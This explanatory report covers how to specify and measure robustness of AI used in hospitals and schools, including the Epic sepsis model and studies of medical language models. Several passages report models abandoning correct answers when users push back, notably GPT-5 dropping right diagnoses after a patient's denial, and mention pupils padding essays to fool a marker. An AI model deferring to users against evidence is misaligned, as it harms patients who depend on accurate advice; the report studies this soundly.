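| Essay marker | Padding with long words | Pupils, on purpose | Likely once word spreads | Medium |
| Essay marker | An unfamiliar kind of question | Exam setters | Every year or two | High |

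Work on self-driving cars offers a way to find entries that people in a meeting would miss. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of poor camera images into five groups: differences between individual parts, ageing, use, environment and interactions with other equipment. Most of these also apply to a hospital ward. For instance, two thermometers of the same model may show different temperatures, and a nurse may enter readings an hour late.

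Disturbances also occur together. After removing impossible cases, Shahbeigi and colleagues count 252 combinations within their five groups. Combining conditions across the groups could give about 80 million. They leave the problem of choosing among these combinations to future work.

Foundation models are large models that can serve many tasks, so especially many things might go wrong. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Xian, Baker and colleagues propose that developers build tests from priority scenarios, meaning the problems people expect in a particular use. A conventional test might allow any change to a patient's record up to a fixed number of letters, while a priority-based test would use errors a tired doctor might make, such as misspelling a drug's name or swapping one disease for another.

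A review of more than 50 biomedical foundation models found that about 31.4% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was consistent performance across several datasets. This is weak evidence because it is generally not known how the datasets differ, and therefore which disturbances the model can handle. Only 9.8% were evaluated on data from outside sites, and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data.

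One of their two sample specifications, for a chatbot that handles requests for non-prescription medicines, covers conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient details, drug interactions, typing errors and questions about drugs that don't exist. The other, for an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans, includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers. These lists supply D and often r, but no measure or permitted fall. A buyer who copied one into a contract would know what the developer had tested but not what counted as a pass.

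Tests should also be realistic. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of tests on medical language models, notes that the test data don't always match routine clinical records in structure or completeness. Ward staff and teachers should therefore help write the list. The list should also record what the buyer has decided to leave out.

### Setting the tolerances

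All the numbers in these requirements are invented. They show the level of detail a buyer needs, and are not recommendations.

| | Sepsis alert | Essay marker |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | When lactate reads up to 15% higher or lower than on the current analyser, sensitivity falls by no more than 5 percentage points from 80%, and false alarms rise by no more than a fifth. Both limits apply overall, to patients over 75 and to patients taking beta blockers. | With up to 4 misspelt words in every 100, the share of marks that match a teacher's falls by no more than 5 points from 90%. The limit applies overall, to pupils with dyslexia and to pupils still learning English. |
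| Resilience: level kept (S) | After any loss of function, a nurse examines at least 85% of patients with sepsis within two hours of the first signs, counted over any 24 hours. | After any loss of function, every pupil has a final mark on results day, and at least 90% of marks match a teacher's. |
| Resilience: noticed within (t1) | 1 hour | 3 school days |
| Resilience: acceptable level back within (t2) | 12 hours, at 90% of patients on normal staffing | 8 school days, with sound marks for all affected essays |

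The sepsis alert has a second measure, false alarms, because a provider could protect sensitivity by making the alert go off more often.

The ward's times follow from S. In the blood-analyser example, the nurses' four-hourly checks caught about 60% of the patients whom the weakened alert missed. If the alert stops altogether and the checks catch the same share of all patients, nurses will examine only about 60% of them in time, so a fallback that was good enough for a partial fault will not be good enough for a full outage.

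Suppose checks every two hours would catch 88% of cases. If cases arise evenly through the day, the hospital must change the rounds within about two and a half hours of the failure to keep its 24-hour figure at 85%. If it takes an hour to notice the failure, it has about an hour and a half left to reorganise. The 12-hour limit is how long the wards could keep up the extra checks with borrowed staff.

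The blood-analyser fault would violate this requirement because nobody noticed it for nine days. An hour is probably too short to notice a partial loss like this, since few patients develop sepsis in any one hour. The hospital could allow a day to notice losses that leave the service above its minimum. The time limit would then depend on a loss's effect, so the requirement still wouldn't need a list of causes.

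The school can take days to correct a fault because nobody uses the marks before their release. It runs the software ten school days before results day. If all 240 essays need marking again, at ten minutes each, the work takes 40 hours. Two teachers who each spend four hours a day on it would finish in five days. If the school takes three days to notice the fault and five to re-mark the essays, it has two days to spare. A fault that surfaces after results day is more urgent, because the school has to correct the marks before it fills the advanced course in September.

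The Prudential Regulation Authority expects tolerances to hold at peak times as well as normal ones. For a school, that means the fortnight before results day, and for a hospital, a winter night with every bed full.

The essay marker's robustness requirement covers essays with up to four misspelt words in 100. Above that limit, the software must withhold the mark and pass the essay to a teacher, much as the MRI assistant in Xian and colleagues' example may refuse a very poor image. The school should look at its pupils' writing before setting the limit. If a quarter of the essays exceed it, teachers will have 60 to mark by hand even when the software is working as intended.

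### Naming who acts

A tolerance has little effect if nobody has the authority to respond when the service breaches it. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend naming who investigates a problem, who decides what to do, who approves continued use and who must be told.

At the hospital, the technician on call could investigate while the night site manager orders the two-hourly checks. Only the medical director could approve running the alert below its tolerance. At the school, the exams officer could investigate, the head of English could order re-marking, and the headteacher could approve the release of marks. Each role needs a deputy in case the person in charge can't be reached.

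Someone also needs permission to stop the system. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm can't trust the underlying data. The same can be true of an AI essay-marking system that returns wrong marks on time. The regulator also requires each firm's board to approve the tolerances, so that the people who control the budget have agreed to what the service must achieve.

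### Common errors

The easiest error to spot is using "robust" without stating what the system must be robust to. If a tender requires "a robust solution suitable for clinical environments", testers have nothing specific to test, so no supplier can be shown to fail. Adding "to real-world data" makes the requirement only slightly more specific.

An average can hide a large drop in performance for one group of patients. Suppose the provider improves the alert, so that its sensitivity with the new analyser falls only from 80% to 77%, which is within the tolerance. But a fifth of the patients with sepsis take beta blockers, which slow the heart, so the alert relies more on lactate to find them. Its sensitivity for these patients falls from 80% to 69%, more than twice the drop the hospital allowed, while its sensitivity for everyone else falls only to 79%.

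Naming the groups fixes this only if the alert starts out performing about equally well for each of them. If it found just 60% of sepsis cases in one group on an ordinary day, that rate could drop to 55% and still meet a five-point limit on the fall. The requirement then needs a minimum rate for each group as well as a maximum fall.

Hospitals and schools also promise recovery times they don't have the staff to meet. The US government's *SAFER Guides* (2025), a set of safety recommendations for electronic health records, include one on planning for outages. According to the Texas Medical Association's *SAFER Guides Help Safeguard Practice Operations During EHR Downtime*, the advice includes reviewing recovery plans every year and keeping paper forms ready. Both are sensible, but paper forms only help if there are enough staff to fill them in.

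The invented hospital has 280 patients on ten wards, and a sepsis check takes three minutes. Checking every patient every four hours takes the equivalent of three and a half nurses working around the clock, and checking every two hours takes seven. The requirement therefore depends on finding three or four extra nurses within an hour and a half, possibly at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. If the hospital can find only one extra nurse, it can pay for more on-call staff, install a simple rule-based alarm as a second fallback, or ask its board to accept a lower S.

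## Measuring robustness

The result of a robustness test depends heavily on which disturbance the tester picks and how they measure its effect. For example, when pupils misspell words, an automated essay marker can lose only two percentage points of accuracy but change about one in eight of the marks it gives.

### What to test against

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 studies of models that support medical decisions and found eight concepts of robustness. The review covers only healthcare, but each concept has a rough counterpart in schools.

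| Robustness to | Healthcare example | School counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Blur or changed brightness in an image | Spelling mistakes, a poor scan of handwriting |
| Missing data | Some test results unavailable | A pupil who missed several quizzes |
| Label noise | Experts disagree about diagnoses in the training data | Teachers disagree about marks in the training data |
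| Imbalanced data | Only 11% of the Covid-19 patients in a dataset died | Very few essays with top marks |
| Feature extraction and selection | Measurements from an ultrasound image vary with its contrast | Word counts vary with the software that makes them |
| Model specification and learning | Results depend on the developer's settings | The same |
| External data and domain shift | A different CT scanner, age group or type of admission | A different school or kind of question |
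| Adversarial attacks | An image altered to fool a cancer classifier | An essay padded to fool the marker |

Balendran and colleagues counted 526 combinations of medical field, data, model and robustness concept, because some studies tested several models or concepts. Input perturbations were the most common concept, at 27% of combinations, and imbalanced data was the least common, at 3%.

Coverage also varied with the type of data and model. Researchers examined missing data in 20% of combinations that used clinical data, and label noise in 23% of those that used images. They tested adversarial attacks only on deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, and mostly on images, with only one study testing them on clinical notes. A hospital whose sepsis alert runs on a simpler model therefore can't use the review to judge whether the alert would resist deliberate tampering.

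The search ended in March 2023, so the review doesn't cover foundation models. The search also relied mainly on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", so it probably missed studies that used terms such as "stability".

Input perturbations, missing data, domain shift and adversarial attacks carry over most directly to education, because they can affect a finished system and a school can test for them. The other four mainly concern how developers build a model. A school can't repeat the training, but it can ask the provider how often two teachers agreed on the marks used to train the model.

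Adversarial attacks may matter more in schools than in hospitals, because pupils have an obvious motive to fool an automated essay marker. Balendran and colleagues argue that patients and clinicians don't encounter such attacks in practice, since the people who make adversarial samples are usually developing or checking a model.

### Running a paired test

A tester should start with plausible disturbances. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* found that only 11 of 33 studies used scenarios resembling real clinical exchanges. The most common problem was deliberate deception that would not arise in ordinary care. Other studies altered a patient's basic attributes or didn't match any real clinical process. Deceptive tests are useful for security, but they don't show how often a tool will fail on an ordinary ward.

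The tester then has to confirm that the disturbance leaves the right answer unchanged. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" changes the medical facts, so a model that changes its answer may be working properly. Someone who knows the task should check at least a sample of the altered inputs, without seeing the model's output.

A robustness test is more useful if it also includes some changes that should alter the answer. Otherwise, an essay marker that gave every essay 12 out of 20 would look perfectly stable. A draft ISO standard (2022) uses "stability" to mean that the output ignores noise and "sensitivity" to mean that it responds to informative changes. Sensitivity has a different meaning in medicine.

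Next, the tester runs the original and altered versions of each input through the same system. A later draft from ISO (2025) uses the term "minimal pair" for two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. If a school instead compared correctly spelt essays with a different set of misspelt ones, it couldn't tell whether the marks differed because of the spelling or because the second set had weaker writers.

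The results should show each level of severity separately. Suppose essay-marking software matches teachers' marks for 90% of correctly spelt essays, 88% of those with four misspelt words in every 100, 78% with eight and 60% with twelve. A single average for "misspelt essays" would hide where agreement starts to fall sharply. The results should also cover each named group.

Under ISO's 2025 draft, testers must try disturbances separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. They must set the pass mark before the test, so that nobody can choose one to suit the results.

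### Five measures and their blind spots

Let Q(0) be performance without a disturbance and Q(d) performance under disturbance d. The retained share of performance is

R(d) = Q(d) / Q(0).

For the essay marker, the ratio is 88/90, or 0.98, with four misspelt words in every 100, and 60/90, or 0.67, with twelve. The ratio makes it easier to compare systems with different tasks, but it doesn't show the starting level. A poor marker that fell from 50% to 49% would also have a ratio of 0.98. The ratio can also mislead if guessing earns a high score. On the ranking measure where 0.5 is chance, a model that fell from 0.98 to 0.5 would have a ratio of 0.51, even though it now ranked patients no better than chance. A provider should therefore report Q(0) and Q(d) as well as the ratio.

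A test usually covers several disturbances, d₁ to dₖ. Their average and worst case are

R(average) = [R(d₁) + … + R(dₖ)] / k

R(worst) = the smallest of R(d₁), …, R(dₖ).

Suppose the essay marker retains 0.98 with spelling mistakes, 0.90 with padding and 0.80 with an unfamiliar question. The average is 0.89 and the worst case is 0.80. If the provider added three mild disturbances to the test, each with 0.98 retained, the average would rise to 0.94 even though the software had not improved. Weighting each disturbance by how often it occurs makes the average more meaningful, though few buyers will have reliable frequencies.

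Adding mild test conditions can't raise a system's worst-case score, but that score may come from a condition that occurs once in ten years. It can also make the system look less robust than it is when samples are small, because the lowest of several scores is often partly due to chance.

Worst-group performance is the lowest result for any named group g:

Q(worst group, d) = the smallest Q(g, d) across all groups.

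Xian and colleagues describe group robustness as the difference in performance between the best and worst groups. This gap is useful for judging fairness, but it can be small because the system performs badly for every group. It also can't reveal a problem in a group that nobody recorded, and results for small groups are often too uncertain to show whether the system passed.

The flip rate is the share of answers that change:

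F(d) = number of cases whose answer changes / number of cases tested.

The flip rate doesn't require the right answers, so a school can calculate it for essays that no teacher has marked. But it doesn't show whether a change made the answer better or worse, and a mark that moves from 12 to 13 counts the same as one that moves from 12 to 5. A low flip rate doesn't prove accuracy either. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of models answering multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders, points out that a question never flips if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

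Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change within a set distance alters the output. If f is the model, x an input and ε the greatest distance allowed, the proof establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

Ordinary testing cannot establish that most systems are robust to every permitted change, because there are too many changes to test. In a 500-word essay, 20 words to misspell can be chosen in more than 10³⁵ ways. A formal method analyses all the permitted changes together. ISO's 2022 draft lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

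The draft gives the example of a photograph that a model correctly classifies as a car. A proof might establish that the classification stays the same for any rotation of up to five degrees. It would cover only that photograph, so the tester needs a new proof for each picture. Some proofs cover all possible inputs, but these are harder to specify, and formal methods in general can be difficult to apply to large networks.

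Small changes can be harmful. Two single-letter edits turn "hypertension" (high blood pressure) into "hypotension" (low blood pressure), so a proof that the output stays the same under such edits could guarantee a wrong answer. A harmless rewording of a whole sentence, however, could fall far outside the permitted distance.

### One thousand essays, with and without spelling mistakes

Suppose the essay marker's provider takes 1,000 correctly spelt essays and makes a copy of each with four misspelt words in every 100. The rubric ignores spelling, so the teacher's mark is right for both versions. The software's marks compare as follows:

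| Original essay | Misspelt copy | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 845 |
| Right | Wrong | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 35 |
| Wrong | A different wrong mark | 40 |
| Wrong | The same wrong mark | 25 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, well within the school's five-point limit. But 130 marks change, a flip rate of 13%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 11% to 15%. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, uses the same method and also reports how often a judgment switches between right and wrong in either direction. For the essay marker, this happens in 90 cases, or 9%.

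The fall in accuracy is small because 35 gains offset most of the 55 losses. Accuracy also does not reflect the 40 essays that moved from one wrong mark to another. For all 130 pupils, the mark depended on spelling, which markers are supposed to ignore under the rubric. Even the 35 gains do not show that the software marks well, since adding spelling mistakes is not a sound way to reach the right mark. If the marks help decide who enters the advanced course, these changes could alter which pupils get a place.

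This kind of cancellation also happens in real models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) studied quantisation, which stores a language model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and found that about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A model's right answers usually score well above the other options, so few of them change. Its wrong answers often score only slightly above the other options, so more of them change, and some become right by chance. In the essay example, 55 of the 900 right marks changed, compared with 75 of the 100 wrong ones.

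The provider can use McNemar's test to check whether the fall in accuracy is larger than chance alone would explain. The test uses only the 90 essays that switched between right and wrong. If spelling made no difference to accuracy, about half would have switched each way, and a split at least as uneven as 55 to 35 would occur about 4.5% of the time. The fall is probably real, though its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

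The essay marker passes overall, but it could still fail the five-point limit for one group. Suppose 150 of the essays are by pupils who are still learning English. The number of these essays that the software marks correctly falls from 129 to 114, or from 86% to 76%. For the other 850 pupils, it falls only from 771 to 766, or about half a point. With only 150 essays, the true fall for pupils learning English could be anywhere from about 4 to 16 points, so the school should ask for a larger sample before treating the failure as certain.

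### Testing at other hospitals and schools

External validation runs the unaltered system on data from a hospital or school that had no part in building it. Unlike a paired test, which changes one thing at a time, it changes many at once. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a local habit of recording temperatures late.

External validation rarely shows why performance changed. The second hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and doctors who use different diagnostic criteria. The data also has no pairs of original and altered inputs, so the tester can't calculate a flip rate.

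Even a different mix of people can change the result. If 40% of pupils at another school were learning English, instead of 15%, the essay marker's accuracy on misspelt essays would be about 84% rather than 88%, although its accuracy for each group would be unchanged. ISO's 2025 draft gives a similar example, in which a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women is used by a population that is 80% male.

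The measure also has to match how staff will use the system. In the London mammography study, for example, the ranking score alone would not have revealed the unsuitable threshold.

"Externally validated" means little until the provider explains how the outside data differed from the data used to build the system. A good result at one outside hospital is weak evidence that the system will work at another, so buyers should ask for a test on their own past records.

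### ISO/IEC 24029 and the Spanish guide

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, an overview from ISO (2021), sets out six steps: state the goals and measures, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system met the goals. If it did not, the team returns to whichever step needs correcting. The overview divides the methods into statistical tests, formal proofs, and empirical methods such as field trials and expert judgement.

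Part 2, which ISO (2023) has published as a full standard, covers formal proofs. Part 3 covers statistical tests, including the paired tests and falls in performance described above. By June 2026, voting on the Part 3 draft had closed, but ISO still listed it as under development. The series gives buyers a shared procedure and vocabulary but doesn't set a pass mark for a sepsis alert or an essay marker.

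Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), adapted the same six steps in a guide for companies preparing to comply with the EU's AI Act. The guide, revised in December 2025, is not legally binding. One of its examples is a system that helps police identify false crime reports. The developer selects equal numbers of reports labelled true and false, then randomly changes 5% of the words in each report using a broad list of Spanish words. The developer compares the system's outputs for the original and altered reports.

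This test is cheap and easy to repeat, but it has two weaknesses. First, it changes ten words in a 200-word report, and a random replacement could remove a "not" or replace "knife" with "bicycle", but the description of the test includes no check that the right answer stays the same. Second, it sets no pass mark. A more useful version would use mistakes that officers make when typing statements, and have an experienced officer check the altered reports. It would also count changes from "true" to "false" separately, since AESIA considers dismissing a genuine complaint especially serious.

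The guide names prEN 18229-2 as the future European standard on accuracy and robustness, but this is out of date. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists that number as a standard on transparency. DIN, a German standards body, lists a separate part on robustness, with a start date of 4 August 2026, on its own project page titled *AI trustworthiness framework*.

### Extra tests for language models

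A language model can give different answers to the same question, so running each version of a question once isn't enough to measure robustness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives an example from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. Asked whether one place was south of another, the model answered correctly in eight runs out of ten. When the researchers swapped the two places in the question, it was right in only three out of ten. In the seven wrong runs, its reasoning was correct until the final yes or no.

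If those rates are typical for this question, two runs of the original wording would differ in correctness 32% of the time, and one run of each wording would differ 62% of the time. A tester who reported only the second figure would blame the rewording for some changes that happen anyway. Testers therefore need the flip rate between repeated runs of the unaltered input as a baseline. Ten runs are also too few to be confident about one question, because a gap at least as wide as eight to three would occur about 7% of the time even if both wordings were equally hard.

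The same issue affects tests that begin only with questions a model got right. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes one such audit, which asked 16 models unmodified medical exam questions and then continued with only the questions they had answered correctly. This method finds failures efficiently, but it cannot count changes from wrong to right. If a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time, it will get some of the selected questions wrong on a second attempt, even if the wording is unchanged. Repeating the original questions shows how many failures to expect from chance alone.

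A rewording test should change the phrasing, the order of information or the language while keeping the meaning fixed. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* compares a model's judgments in English with its judgments after a change of language. It also swaps the order of the two answers the model judges, since order and language can interact. A school using a language model to compare essays could run the same check by swapping which essay comes first.

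A long conversation gives a model more chances to abandon a right answer. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an early test of how models respond when a user challenges their answers, recorded the direction of each change. When judging whether summaries were consistent, eight of ten models changed more often from "consistent" to "inconsistent" than the other way. *Who Flips?* (2026) used a harder challenge, a plausible argument for a wrong answer written by the same model or a different one. It found that answers about moral disputes and professional law changed more readily than answers about mathematics, and that ordinary accuracy scores could miss important differences between models.

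A tester should report the share of correct answers that a model still gives after each turn, because small losses add up. If a model dropped 5% of its remaining correct answers at each challenge, only about 54% would remain after 12 turns, the length of Xian and colleagues' pharmacy example. The test should also include challenges in which the user is right. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly against false arguments but would fail to correct a real mistake that a nurse pointed out.

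### Disturbances nobody listed

All these tests depend on someone anticipating what could go wrong. ISO's 2025 draft acknowledges that no list of circumstances to test can be exhaustive. It recommends collecting data on failures in live use to discover new kinds of disturbance. This improves later tests but comes too late to protect the people affected by the first failure.

More powerful methods also require a person to define which changes count, even when a program searches millions of altered inputs for failures or a formal proof covers every change within a set distance. External validation depends less on people anticipating problems, but it covers only the conditions that occurred at the chosen sites during the test.

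Suppose the school's new exam software cuts off every essay at 600 words without warning. If nobody tested the essay marker on incomplete essays, it could pass every test in its contract and still give low marks to the pupils who wrote the most.

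## What tests show about the robustness of healthcare AI

Healthcare AI has repeatedly proved less robust in tests than its headline scores suggest. A sepsis model used in hundreds of US hospitals ranked patients well in some places and worse than chance in others. Language models that do well on medical exams have changed their advice because a patient's message contained typing errors. Most of this evidence concerns moves to a new hospital and changes of wording. Much less of it covers changes over time at a hospital that already uses the system.

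### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The best-known outside test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which evaluated Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, far below Epic's own figure. A score of 0.63 means that, given one random stay with sepsis and one without, the model would assign the higher risk to the stay with sepsis 63% of the time.

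The Michigan test changed the definition of sepsis as well as the hospital. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects both changes, and only the change of hospital is a matter of robustness. Later tests elsewhere gave scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

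Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list three likely faults in the first version: its definition of sepsis, its poor fit to other hospitals, and its use of antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after someone had spotted the problem. The new version uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

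Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems just after each had switched to a new version of its alert system. The new version triggered the alerts, while the old one ran without triggering any.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
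| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The original version's ranking scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. The new version's score fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures, so its predictions did not simply reflect what doctors already knew.

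The differences between sites are still large. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Similarly, in the London mammography study, an old threshold no longer suited the new images. The sepsis model did best at sites where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops during a hospital stay, often in a patient with several other illnesses. Four sites are too few to confirm this, but a specialist hospital would be unwise to expect the model to match its MetroHealth score.

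The last row of the table concerns missing data. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%. Some of these patients may have been so ill on arrival that an alert would have added little. But a hospital with a slow laboratory will get less from the model than its ranking score implies.

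All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own records, so the study can't show how it performs without that adjustment. The alerts may also have prompted some of the antibiotic and culture orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. The number of sepsis cases did not rise after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

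### How a model learns the hospital and not the disease

A model can score well for the wrong reason at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Zech and colleagues (2018) and DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied chest X-ray models that relied on cues specific to a hospital, which researchers call shortcuts.

Suppose developers train a pneumonia model on 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. Hospital A mostly X-rays very sick patients, and 400 of its images show pneumonia. Hospital B X-rays many people for routine checks, and only 20 of its images show pneumonia. Technicians at hospital A use a small metal letter that appears in the corner of every image.

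A model that relied only on the letter would give its higher score to 400 of the 420 pneumonia cases. Its ranking score on all 2,000 images would be 0.79. At a third hospital that doesn't use the letter, every image would get the same score, and the ranking score would drop to 0.5.

Training favours any cue that predicts the answer, and a metal letter is easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung. Testing the model on images set aside from training would not reveal the problem, because those images have the letter too. Scoring each hospital separately would reveal it, because the model's ranking score within each hospital is 0.5, no better than chance. Cropping out the letter helps only if nothing else in the image, such as the scanner's contrast, identifies the hospital.

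### Exam questions without the right answer

Language models may also use a shortcut, because many medical exam questions are online and a model can learn which words tend to go with which answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this by taking 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard question set, and replacing each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct.

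Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each gave 18 to 25 fewer correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which had the smallest losses, were the only reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The figures are rough because there were so few questions. DeepSeek-R1's fall of 9 percentage points could be from about 3 to 19.

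Choosing "None of the other answers" is harder than answering an ordinary multiple-choice question, for people as well as models, because the candidate must be sure that every other option is wrong rather than just find the best one. No doctors or students took the altered test, so it is impossible to say how much of Llama's drop in score came from the harder format. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed.

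### The same symptoms in a different tone

Real patients' messages are written differently from exam questions. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med on patients' messages altered in nine ways that left the symptoms unchanged. The messages came from a set of cancer cases and from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.

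The researchers converted each reply into three yes-or-no recommendations: managing at home, seeing a clinician, and having a test or referral. They ran the original messages repeatedly to measure normal variation, and counted only changes above it. The table shows how six of the nine alterations affected advice on managing at home.

| Alteration | Extra changes in advice (percentage points) | Extra cases of wrongly reduced care (percentage points) |
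|---|---|---|
| Colourful language, such as "wow" and "really" | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language, such as "maybe" | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

A model wrongly reduced care when it switched to advising a patient to manage at home, although clinicians thought the patient needed more help. These errors increased even though overall accuracy did not change, so other kinds of error must have become less common. Some effects also differed by sex. With extra spaces, for instance, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

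In a second experiment, the models had to name the disease in 1,333 exam-style cases, some of them presented as conversations. Every alteration lowered accuracy by between 5 and 9 percentage points in every format. Changes as different as capitals, typing errors and a change of gender reduced accuracy by similar amounts, which suggests general instability more than a weakness for any one of them. Gourabathina and colleagues warn against expecting a given alteration to have a predictable effect.

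The main weakness is that the smallest of the four models both rewrote the messages to change gender and tone and turned every model's replies into a yes or no. The researchers checked its work by hand, but any mistakes they missed could look like changes in advice. Clinicians' answers were available for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

### Medical questions without the picture

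Microsoft researchers tested whether six models that read both images and text really use the images (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Readiness*). They used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Each had five options, so guessing would earn about 20%. The table leaves out the sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, which gave meaningless output in the reordering test.

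| Model | With image | Without image | With image, options reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 70.3% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 64.0% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

Four of the models scored well above chance without the picture. They may have memorised some questions or learned which diagnoses are usually correct. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the safest response for a patient when a scan is missing, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Buyers comparing scores should therefore ask how the test treated refusals.

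Gu and colleagues also report that trivial changes make models switch answers. The evidence for this is weaker when the image is present, because reordering the options in that case changed accuracy by at most about five points in either direction. The results for this test don't include a flip rate, which would settle the question by showing how often models changed their answers.

Another test checked whether the models changed their answers when they should. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. They acknowledge that some of the new pictures may simply have been harder to read.

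The single robustness score that combines these tests is hard to interpret, because one part penalises a model for losing accuracy without the image, while another penalises it for keeping too much of its accuracy. The separate test results are more useful.

### Results from 2026

Developers release new models faster than researchers publish tests of them. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, from June 2026, still examines GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The scores from 2025, and most of those from 2026, are for models that have since been replaced.

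In the most informative of the 2026 studies, *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave seven models 240 clinical cases, both in a clean form and with complications found in real conversation, such as irrelevant detail, emotional language, events out of order, or a patient who contradicts the test results. In the clean versions, the models identified between 92.5% and 95% of the relevant facts on average.

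Contradictions caused the most worrying errors. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking. GPT-5 diagnosed the clean version correctly but dropped that diagnosis after the denial. Across the 40 cases of this type, GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its correct judgments, compared with 15% for Qwen3-Max, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for DeepSeek. Shen and colleagues suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to patients, but they did not test this. All four models were steadier when judging which problem was most urgent, reversing only about 5% of their correct answers.

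On an index of how well models extract information, emotional language lowered GPT-5's score by 39% but raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%. Shorter answers also score higher on this index, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model missed more facts. Still, given these opposite results, a hospital can't assume that different models have the same weaknesses.

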